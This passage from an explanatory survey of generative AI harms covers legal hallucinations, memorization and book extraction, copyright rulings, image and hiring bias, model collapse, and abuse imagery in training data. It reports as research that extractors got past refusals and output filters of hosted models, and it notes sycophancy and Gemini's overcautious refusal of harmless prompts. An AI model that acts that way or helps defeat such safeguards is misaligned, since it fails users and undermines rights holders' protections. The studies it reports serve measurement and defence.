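These counts leave out many cases. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court has issued a decision about the false material, so the count excludes fake citations that nobody notices and those that the other side spots before the parties settle. Researchers at Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations in open court, because no written opinion existed yet. Chatbots also give false answers outside court proceedings. In *Moffatt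 v. Air Canada*, a customer had to go to a tribunal after an airline's chatbot misinformed him about fares, but most people who receive a false answer have no reason to take it to a court or tribunal.

The counts can also overstate the problem. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. Some of his entries concern the same judgment. Neither total gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI. That number has certainly grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges have also learned to look for such errors. The count can therefore rise while the error rate falls, and the error rate probably has fallen. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of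 questions about federal court cases, and notes large improvements since.

The record is still strong evidence of harm. Even when the court catches the error, the other side has paid someone to search for a nonexistent case, and judges complain that the issue distracts them from the merits. People who represent themselves are especially at risk because they may start from a popular misconception about the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* considers it likely that a model will accept the misconception and build on it, a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

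### What retrieval and citation checks catch

The most common way to reduce false statements is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents, adds the relevant passages to the request and instructs the model to answer from them. Retrieval helps, but less than the companies selling it once suggested. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, though less often than GPT-4 on its own. These products have changed since the tests, but the library cites a 2026 federal appeals case as a sign that the problem continues.

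Retrieval can fail at each step. The search may return nothing useful, and a model rewarded for guessing during training may answer anyway. The search may also return the wrong passage or an outdated one. Even with the right passage, the model may misreport it, which is the fault that Vectara's test measures. The crown prosecutor's invented precedent came from a search, so using a search engine does not guarantee an accurate answer.

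Automatic citation checkers extract each reference from the finished text and look it up in a database of real cases. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers free tools for this, and Charlotin has also built a checker. The method takes little effort and, if the database is complete, shows almost conclusively that a cited case does not exist. It would have caught the invented cases in the *Mata v. Avianca* brief.

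Checking that cited cases exist does much less to catch a real case that the text describes wrongly. Charlotin's entry for a British immigration case from November 2025 lists one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones, so this check would have caught only one of the five. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a worse outcome in Delaware. After opponents complained of fabricated quotations in a brief, the lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided. A program that searches for fake quotations would pass the corrected brief, even though the brief still misleads the court just as much as the original did.

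### Abstention and its price

The clearest measurements are for abstention. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on four leading models, using SimpleQA questions without web search. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system replied "I don't know". The table gives the results per hundred questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

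| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The method cut wrong answers by about two thirds in three of the models and by one third in Claude Opus 4.5. With it, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. That is an excellent trade in a hospital, but perhaps a poor one where mistakes do little harm. All four models score lower with the method on a test that counts only right answers.

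The consistency check works because invented details tend to vary, as DeepSeek's three birthdays did. It cannot catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time. Enough of those remained that, with 3 points deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5 would still score about zero, no better than a program that never answered. Even when told the penalty, all four models, without the check, answered so many questions wrongly at penalties of 3 and 9 points that they would have scored higher by answering none.

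*PhantomBench* (2026) asked small open-weight models about concepts that do not exist. They hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what the concept meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed, so the wording of a request can lead a model into an error it would otherwise avoid. Gemma 3 had the highest overall rate, at 73.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, at 7.3%. But the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so a deployer who measures only hallucinations could choose the least useful model.

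### Human review and misplaced trust

Human reviewers can catch faults that software cannot, such as a wrong description of a real case, but they are unreliable when they are also the people who wanted the answer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers believed that the cases they cited were real. They could not tell from the text, because a model describes an invented judgment as fluently as a real one, with names, dates and a docket number. Asking the model to confirm its answer adds little, since the confirmation comes from the same source as the error.

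Showing a confidence score beside each answer may not be enough, and source links help only readers who open them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that in many applications it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to show it with a low score, because some users disregard such warnings.

Review also takes time, and how much depends on the task. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two and read the relevant passage in ten. To be sure a summary has left nothing out, a doctor must read all forty pages of the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

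In the Delaware case, the opposing side found the false quotations and then objected to the correction too. Lawyers have a strong reason to check whatever the other side cites. Few other readers of a model's answers have an opponent with that incentive, so errors in medical notes, school work and office reports probably go unnoticed for much longer than errors in court.

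## Reproduction of private data and copyrighted work

Generative models can memorize training examples, storing them so that they can be reproduced almost exactly. If the example is a patient's photograph or a novel still in copyright, an accurate copy is harmful. This differs from a model inventing a person's birthday, which happens when it has stored too little about them.

### Copies, near copies and style

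Researchers can seldom read a stored example from a model's weights, so they look for it in the output. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) calls this extraction and notes that a model may have memorized text that nobody manages to extract.

An exact copy repeats the training text word for word. A near copy has small changes, such as a missing phrase or, in a picture, some blurring. Imitation of style copies how an author writes or a painter paints, but no particular passage or picture. Copyright generally protects passages but not style, so a new story in the style of Haruki Murakami raises different questions from a copied page of his work.

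Short matches are weak evidence of memorization, because a model that writes good English will produce many common phrases without having memorized them. Tests on text therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In a ten-token test reported in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), the language model OLMo 2 32B correctly continued Wikipedia passages it had never trained on about 24% as often as passages it had trained on.

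### Why models memorize repeated and unusual examples

Each time a sentence appears in training, the model's weights shift slightly towards repeating it. Later examples may undo the effect of a single appearance, but a sentence copied across a thousand websites shifts the weights the same way a thousand times. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It could still complete a few passages from one such book, but these were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, which it had probably learned from other sources.

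A unique example can be memorized for a different reason. Suppose a collection has a million photographs of dogs and one X-ray of a rare fracture. A model can predict most of the dog photographs fairly well by learning what dogs look like in general. No other picture helps with the fracture, so the model can reduce its error on the X-ray only by storing details of it. Larger models have more capacity to store such details.

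### The Stable Diffusion experiment of 2023

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) searched Stable Diffusion 1.4's output for copies of its training images. They focused on the 350,000 most duplicated of the 160 million training images, where they most expected to find copies. They used each image's caption as a prompt and generated 500 pictures per caption, or 175 million in total.

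Because the random starting noise normally makes each picture different, the group suspected a memorized image if at least 10 of the 500 pictures for a caption were nearly identical. They then compared the result with the training data. They measured the distance between two images as

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are corresponding pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the number of values. A distance of 0.15 or less counted as a match. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

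This test found 94 copies, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. (The paper describes the additions as "a further 13", which would make only 107.) The group therefore recovered about one in 3,200 of the images it tried. The rate for ordinary prompts was surely much lower, because the search concentrated on duplicates. For a caption that met the group's criterion, however, at least 2% of attempts gave nearly the same picture, so dividing 109 by the 175 million images generated would greatly understate how often such captions produced copies.

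Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public, had memorized more. The group recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images it tried, and 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which occurred only once in the training data. The same search in Stable Diffusion recovered none of 10,000 unusual images.

These counts describe models from 2022. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites later work showing that copies of only part of a picture, which a comparison of whole images can miss, are harder to detect and prevent. It also cites evidence that the small add-ons people train to adapt an image model memorize more when they are larger, so users can create new copies that the developer never sees.

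### Books recovered from language models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. They moved through each book in overlapping windows of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}).$$

Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the product is only about 0.5%. The group counted a passage as memorized if $p$ was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the test on a novel published after the Llama models finished training. Apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion.

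Most of the models had memorized little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorized passages covering about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. The figure for *The Alchemist* was 49%, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to write out almost all of *Harry Potter* starting from the book's first few words.

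Hosted models have safeguards against this, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long passages from four such models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They supplied the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Two models refused until the group bypassed their safeguards. The table gives the results for the same *Harry Potter* book, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

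| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Safeguards bypassed to start | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because each figure comes from one run with settings chosen for that model. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the group recovered more when it restarted at each later chapter, so its low figure partly reflects refusals. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case, as most of the group's experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

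Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make the most dramatic claim, and the weakest, in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books left out of that training, and reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at every excerpt, and that the summaries may have leaked some of the wording. Cooper worked on the two studies with the stricter measures, so this is partly a dispute between rival methods, but the objection is sound. In the experiments on authors other than the one used for training, matches covered 48.5% of a book on average. By Liu and colleagues' breakdown, only 5.6% of that coverage, or less than 3% of the book, came from passages longer than 50 words.

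Cooper still accepts that the longest passages, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine copies. Passages of more than 50 words from GPT-4o covered 69% of *Coraline*. Before the extra training, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of any test book, so its ordinary output had not shown what it stored.

People who are not trying to extract training data see much less copied text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of three open models against their complete training data. Between 0.14% and 0.52% of outputs were copies of at least 50 tokens when the prompt was the opening of a training document, compared with at most 0.03% when the prompts were ordinary sentences. Models given no prompt, or a single common word, often copied as much as those given the opening of a document, but most of the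 copied text was software licences, code and templates. The models had not been trained to chat, so the rates for a service like ChatGPT could be quite different.

### Privacy harm and copyright harm

Privacy violations and copyright infringement need separate assessments, even when one experiment produces evidence of both. If a model reproduces a home address, it infringes no copyright, but the address can help a stalker find someone. Reproducing a page of *Frankenstein* doesn't infringe copyright either, because the novel is in the public domain.

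Nasr and colleagues found that 58% of the images they recovered from Stable Diffusion were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. All of the images were already online, which limits the additional harm. But people do not always choose which pictures of them appear online, and the images used to train Stable Diffusion included medical pictures of several patients that were never meant to be public.

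An attacker may also learn something private without recovering a training example. In tests on small image models, Nasr and colleagues could correctly identify 71% of the training images, while mistaking 1% of other images for training images. If every picture in a collection came from patients with the same disease, knowing that someone's picture was in it would reveal the diagnosis.

A language model may correctly infer private facts about a person without having memorized them. Given a woman's public posts about her commute, her appetite and a clinic appointment, it might work out where she lives and that she is pregnant. Deleting her data from the training set would not prevent this, because the clues are in the request. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, therefore treat inferred information separately from collected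 information, with its own questions about accuracy, legal basis and retention.

Copyright harm can arise when a developer copies works to train a model, even if the model does not memorize them, and again when the model outputs a copy. By January 2026, US courts had decided two cases about language models, and in both they held that training can be fair use, within limits. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the plaintiffs in both cases had failed to show that the models could output substantial parts of their books. Even a long extract may not replace the original in the market, because few readers would pay $120 and send hundreds of requests to get an imperfect copy of *Harry Potter*.

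### Whether a model contains copies

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether a model can itself be a copy of works used to train it.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about output after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts. Its main remaining copyright argument was that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by supplying Stable Diffusion there. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow part of its trade mark claim, over images that carried its watermarks.

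*GEMA v. OpenAI* concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. The Munich court held that the model contained the lyrics, and that both storing and outputting them infringed copyright. The lyrics counted as stored even though they existed only as numerical weights, because the software could turn them back into text. Germany's exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it permits copying for analysis and the model had kept the works themselves. The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output.

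The courts applied different laws to different evidence. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, chose nine works and showed that the model could output them. Getty argued that a model was an infringing copy if making it had involved copying, even if no copy remained inside, and did not rely on recovering particular photographs. The British provision concerns dealing in an infringing copy, while the German court applied a broad right against reproduction in any form.

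The technical evidence fits a narrow reading of both judgments. Nasr and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion had memorized some training images, so it would be wrong to say that it stores none. But they recovered 109 out of 160 million images, which does not show that any particular Getty photograph is in the model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that memorization varies greatly between models, versions and individual works. A court would therefore do better to consider whether the specific model contains the work in dispute than whether models in general contain copies.

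Neither ruling settles the law. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July, when the Munich court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno. That decision, reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026), was not yet final either. In November, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*).

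### Treatments before and after training

Most treatments either have to come before training or depend on control of a hosted service.

| Treatment | Effect on a model already trained | Effect on open weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | None until the developer retrains | None |
| Opt-outs | None until the developer retrains | None |
| Licensing | Can permit copying, but leaves the model unchanged | Can permit copying if the licence covers users |
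| Output filters | Block some copies on a hosted service | None unless the user installs a filter |
| Deletion requests | Can lead to blocked output; removal from the weights usually needs retraining | None |

Nasr and colleagues tested removing duplicates from a collection of 50,000 small images. After software removed 5,275 near-duplicates, a newly trained model reproduced 986 training images, down 23% from 1,280. They expected a larger effect on collections like Stable Diffusion's, where copying depended more heavily on duplication. The method cannot protect an image that appears only once. It also works poorly for a famous novel, because deleting a second copy of the file leaves the passages quoted in reviews and on fan sites.

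An opt-out lets a copyright owner tell developers not to train on a work, but it works only if the developer identifies every copy. Liu and colleagues found 80 of their 81 test books in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books, and a notice on the publisher's website does not remove those copies. Licensing covers permission and payment, but a model can memorize a licensed book just as easily. A publisher may also allow training but forbid long extracts in the output. Neither measure does much to protect a person whose photograph someone else owns and licenses.

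Filters compare output with protected works and block close matches. During the book experiments, Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a link explaining its copyright safeguards, but Ahmed and colleagues got past this by changing their requests and settings. A filter can still prevent much accidental copying if it has the work on its list and can detect slightly altered copies. It would not resolve the Munich court's objection to storage, because the lyrics remain in the model.

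Further training does not reliably delete what a model has memorized. Barmina and colleagues compared the model Comma with a version trained on another 30 billion tokens, two thirds of them from a Danish collection. The later version reproduced long passages of Comma's original training data only modestly less often. Liu and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced little of their test books, but that training it on Murakami's novels brought back most of what the original version could produce. When someone asks for deletion, the developer may therefore block the answer while the information stays in the weights. To remove it reliably, the developer would have to delete every copy from the training data and retrain the model from scratch.

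Cooper and colleagues note that US courts can order the destruction of infringing material, which might include a model. If a court ordered Meta to destroy Llama 3.1 70B, Meta could delete its own copies, but anyone who had downloaded the model could still use it to reproduce most of *Harry Potter*.

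## Stereotypes and sameness in output

An image model can reproduce patterns across its training pictures even when it copies none of them. If most photographs of engineers on the web show men, a request for "an engineer" will usually produce a man. Users rarely notice the pattern because each picture looks plausible on its own. Researchers find it through audits, in which they send a system the same requests many times and count the results.

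### How a skew gets in and grows

Image captions can worsen the effect of skewed training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures for 62 occupations with LAION, the public collection of captioned images used to train the model. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The model learns to associate women with "female mechanic" and the word "mechanic" alone mostly with men, so a user who types just "mechanic" will probably get a picture of a man.

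Developers' later choices can add to the skew. *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, reports that OpenAI found that filtering explicit images out of DALL-E 2's training data had amplified bias. Preference training rewards whatever raters like, so if raters prefer images of conventional-looking doctors, the model will produce more of them.

A prompt also leaves out most of what a picture must show. "A doctor" doesn't specify age, sex or skin colour, so the software has to supply all three. If 60% of the doctors in the training data were men and the software always chose the most likely option, every doctor it drew would be a man. Real generators keep some randomness, but most also strengthen the prompt's influence at each denoising step. This makes the pictures clearer but less varied, and can turn a moderate skew into a large one.

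### One set of pictures, four verdicts

The measured size of a model's bias depends on the baseline. Suppose women hold 40% of the jobs in an occupation but appear in 10% of its generated images. Their share of the images is one-fourth of their share of the jobs and one-fifth of what equal representation would give them. If women appear in 20% of the training pictures for that occupation, the model has halved their share. If they appear in 10% of the training pictures whose captions resemble the user's prompt, the model has not amplified the skew, which comes entirely from the data.

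Seshadri and colleagues ran into this problem with real pictures. They measured amplification as

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|,$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images. For engineers, $G$ was 10 and $T$ was 25, which gives 15 points of amplification. But among training pictures whose captions did not mention gender, only 10% of the engineers were women, and on that baseline the amplification is zero. Across all the occupations, the average fell from 12.57 points to 4.35 once the group compared prompts only with similar captions that left gender out.

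The lower figure suggests that a developer should work on the captions and the data before blaming the model, but the pictures are no fairer, since users still see one woman among ten engineers.

### Early audits of Stable Diffusion

The best-known audits examined models from 2022. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations and compared them with US workforce figures. Software classified every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as a woman, and 99% of software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the workforce. These percentages are rough because the software used the same kind of image encoding as Stable Diffusion. Rewording the prompt often didn't help, and most pictures of "a white poor person" still showed someone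 with dark skin.

Luccioni and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 146 professions, three systems and 210 pictures per profession from each system. They grouped the pictures by their resemblance to others made from prompts such as "woman" or "Black man", rather than labelling anyone's gender. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the US workforce in the professions with the fewest women and in those with the most, but it underrepresented women in mixed professions. Where women made up 47% of workers, about 32% of its pictures fell into the groups associated with women, compared with 6% for DALL-E 2.

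*Stable Biases* reports in summary that Bloomberg's reporters generated 300 faces for each of 14 jobs, half of the jobs well paid and half badly paid. Women were scarce in the prestigious jobs, and darker-skinned people were over-represented among low-paid workers and criminals. The reporters discussed the results in 2023 in Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* As that title shows, a comparison with workforce figures is easily mistaken for a comparison with human prejudice, which these audits did not measure.

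### Image generators since then

Newer models have not improved steadily. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions of Stable Diffusion, released between 2022 and 2024, to make 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations.

| Version | Pictures showing men | Average distance from an equal split, in points | Average shortfall of women against the US workforce, in points | Pictures showing white people |
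|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | 27.1 | 56.7% |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 27.6 | 57.1% |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 31.2 | 60.7% |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 20.4 | 62.0% |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is a quarter closer than version 1.5 to the gender balance of the workforce, but no closer to an equal split. The two measures can differ because a set of images showing only female nurses nearly matches the workforce but is as far as possible from an equal split. The workforce figures are uncertain because they depend on how occupations are grouped. "Scientist" is 48% female only if physicists, at about 20%, are averaged with psychologists, at about 75%. Gupta and Brown also ran every version at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width that the two newest were designed for, which makes the comparison between versions less reliable.

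*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested 30 professions on DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and two other models. Its only standard was a 1:1 gender ratio, and it found a significant departure from that ratio in more than 110 of 120 cases. This is a severe test, since a generator that matched the US workforce would fail it for pilots, nurses and many other professions.

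Leading commercial systems also have strong defaults, sometimes in opposite directions. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 3,200 pictures in January 2026 from four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 71% of the time. Software classed about 96% of the people in the two models' pictures as white. Small changes in wording could reverse the gender balance. GPT Image 1.5 showed men in 99% of pictures of "a human being" but in only 27.5% of pictures of "someone".

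Counting men and women misses subtler differences. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) scored the attractiveness of 51,300 faces that 27 generators produced from prompts that never mentioned looks. On both of their main automated measures, faces from prompts for white people scored higher than those for Black and Nigerian people in every generator. To check whether the measures themselves favour white faces, they also applied them to photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures.

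Automated scores also suggested that newer generators were making more ordinary-looking people, but human raters did not see this. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) likewise found that standard bias measures agreed only partly with users' judgements. A developer that relies on an automated score may therefore report progress that people cannot see.

Alvero and colleagues also provide rare evidence of harm. In an experiment with 570 adults, those who had seen especially attractive generated faces were less willing to advance real candidates to an interview. Retouched photographs did not have this effect.

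### Language models that judge job applicants

Hiring needs a different baseline, because two identical résumés should get the same answer whatever name is at the top. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on about 24,000 pairs of résumés that were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced the white candidate more often by 2.1 percentage points, a larger gap than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found at big US companies. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so the claim of a reversal between generations depends on a single older model. The evidence that many later models favour Black candidates is much stronger.

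Salary estimates are less reassuring. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, several of them now old, what each candidate would earn. All five gave estimates 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions, or $700 to $1,960 on a $70,000 salary. Part of the gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions used the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. An employer therefore learns little about a model's pay recommendations by testing whom it would call for interview.

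Most of this work is in English and uses American categories. In an Indian setting, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) asked models to invent names for people in various occupations. Surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official terms for groups that have long faced exclusion, appeared less often than others. An audit built around Black and white American names would not detect this. For the same reason, Lim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AssurAI*, built a Korean test set of 11,480 items covering 35 risks, including negative stereotypes.

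### Gemini's correction and its new error

In February 2024 Google launched a feature in its Gemini app that made pictures of people. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce players of one ethnicity. Users soon found that it also produced racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white versions of the US Founding Fathers, as MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reported. Google suspended all images of people about three weeks after the launch.

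In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the Google executive responsible, gave two causes. The tuning had not allowed for requests where the images clearly should not show a range of people, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts. An audit that used only open requests, such as "a football player", would have recorded an improvement. To catch the new error, testers also needed prompts that named a group or a historical setting.

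*Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem of a system changing or ignoring a characteristic that the user has specified. However, removing the correction brings back the old fault. When Balestri gave open prompts to a newer Google generator, almost all the pictures were of white people.

### What should the output match?

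People who want generated pictures to match the world can point out that women are 9% of US pilots, so a series of pictures in which half the pilots are women would misinform. But workforces differ between countries. Bianchi and colleagues used US figures because the training data was assembled there, which doesn't help a user in Lagos. Present-day figures also reflect past exclusion, and advocates of equal representation don't want software to keep teaching children that pilots are men. Equal representation is easy to define for two sexes but much harder for ethnicity, where someone has to decide how many groups get an equal share.

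When a request is specific, following it avoids both difficulties. Raghavan promises this in his post for prompts such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and the same principle covers requests for the Founding Fathers. The principle gives no guidance for a prompt such as "a pilot", which doesn't specify what the person should look like.

The most sensible rule is probably to follow explicit requests and historical facts first, then choose a baseline for open prompts according to the use. A recruitment poster might aim for equality, while a chart of the labour market should match the labour market. The choice is partly political, and the US government has told NIST to remove references to diversity from the AI RMF. The deployer should write the baseline down before the audit, because otherwise it can call Stable Diffusion 3 Medium an improvement or a failure depending on which baseline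 it picks.

### When everyone gets the same thing

Output can be free of stereotypes and still be monotonous. A generator could show men and women equally often but give them all the same age, clothes and kitchen. In Balestri's audit, the average person looked about 27 in Gemini's pictures and 32 in GPT Image's, and children and old people were rare. Bianchi and colleagues found that 99% of Stable Diffusion's front doors most resembled its North American ones. Such pictures may serve each user well enough, but readers see less variety when thousands of websites and textbooks use them.

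Switching products may not help. Alvero and colleagues tested 27 generators from many developers, and all showed the same racial ordering on the main measures. Products built on one model can also inherit its faults, though only partly. Luccioni and colleagues tested 11 popular systems derived from Stable Diffusion and found that the diversity of their output varied with their further training.

Shared faults matter most where a model makes decisions. Suppose ten employers each have an even chance of rejecting a qualified applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer, it is one in two. Real employers use different settings and advertise different jobs, so the true figure would lie in between. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a US judge allowed class-action discrimination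 claims to proceed against Workday, whose screening software is used by a large share of big American companies. The claims are unproven, but a fault in such widely used software could affect many applicants.

### Model collapse and how to avoid it

Variety can also shrink from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a word appears once in a million-word collection, and a model learns every word's frequency perfectly and writes a million new words. The chance that the rare word is missing from the new text is $(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 37%. If it is missing, a model trained only on that text cannot learn it, and other rare words will disappear in later rounds. Researchers call this progressive loss model collapse. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the two studies that made it well known, by Alemohammad and colleagues in 2023 and Shumailov and colleagues in 2024.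 Both found that models degrade when trained repeatedly on generated data without enough fresh real data.

Even then, collapse can be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) showed that, for simple statistical models, the number of training rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original data.

The most important condition for model collapse is that developers discard the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested this across models of several sizes and types. The models moved towards collapse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when the output was added to the real data and all of it was kept. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that many other studies agree, and that errors stay within a fixed limit when the data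 is kept. In theoretical work reviewed in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), avoiding collapse likewise requires that real data remain a substantial part of the mixture.

Predictions of inevitable collapse therefore assume that developers will discard older human text, which still exists and which they have every reason to keep. A limit on the average error protects rare material less well, so a small language or an unusual disease could fade from the output while overall scores hold steady. Developers can guard against this by keeping dated collections of human work and testing rare subjects separately.

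## Sexual abuse imagery and deceptive media

Image generators can make sexual pictures of real people, including children, and false pictures of public figures. A sexual fake harms the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a count of such images is evidence of harm. Counts of deceptive advertisements are much weaker evidence, because an advertisement does harm mainly when someone believes it.

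### Combining concepts and training on abuse

An image model can combine things that never appeared together in its training data. If it is trained on separate pictures of astronauts and horses, it can draw an astronaut riding a horse. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography can produce sexual images of children, even if its training data contained no abuse. The training data also doesn't need to include pictures of the victim, because the user of an image editor supplies the photograph.

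Innocent photographs of children contribute to the problem when models are trained on them. Human Rights Watch (2024) found personal photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in a dataset used to train image generators. It warned that training on photographs of real children enables a model to make convincing fakes of any child.

Training data can also contain pictures of real children being abused. Each copy a developer downloads violates the child again, and a model may memorize a picture that appears many times.

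### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the dataset linked to Stable Diffusion, lists the web addresses and captions of about 5.8 billion images. The German nonprofit LAION compiled it from a crawl of the public web, and developers download the images themselves. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harm.

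His group relied on hashes, short codes that software computes from a file, instead of viewing the images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar after small changes, such as resizing.

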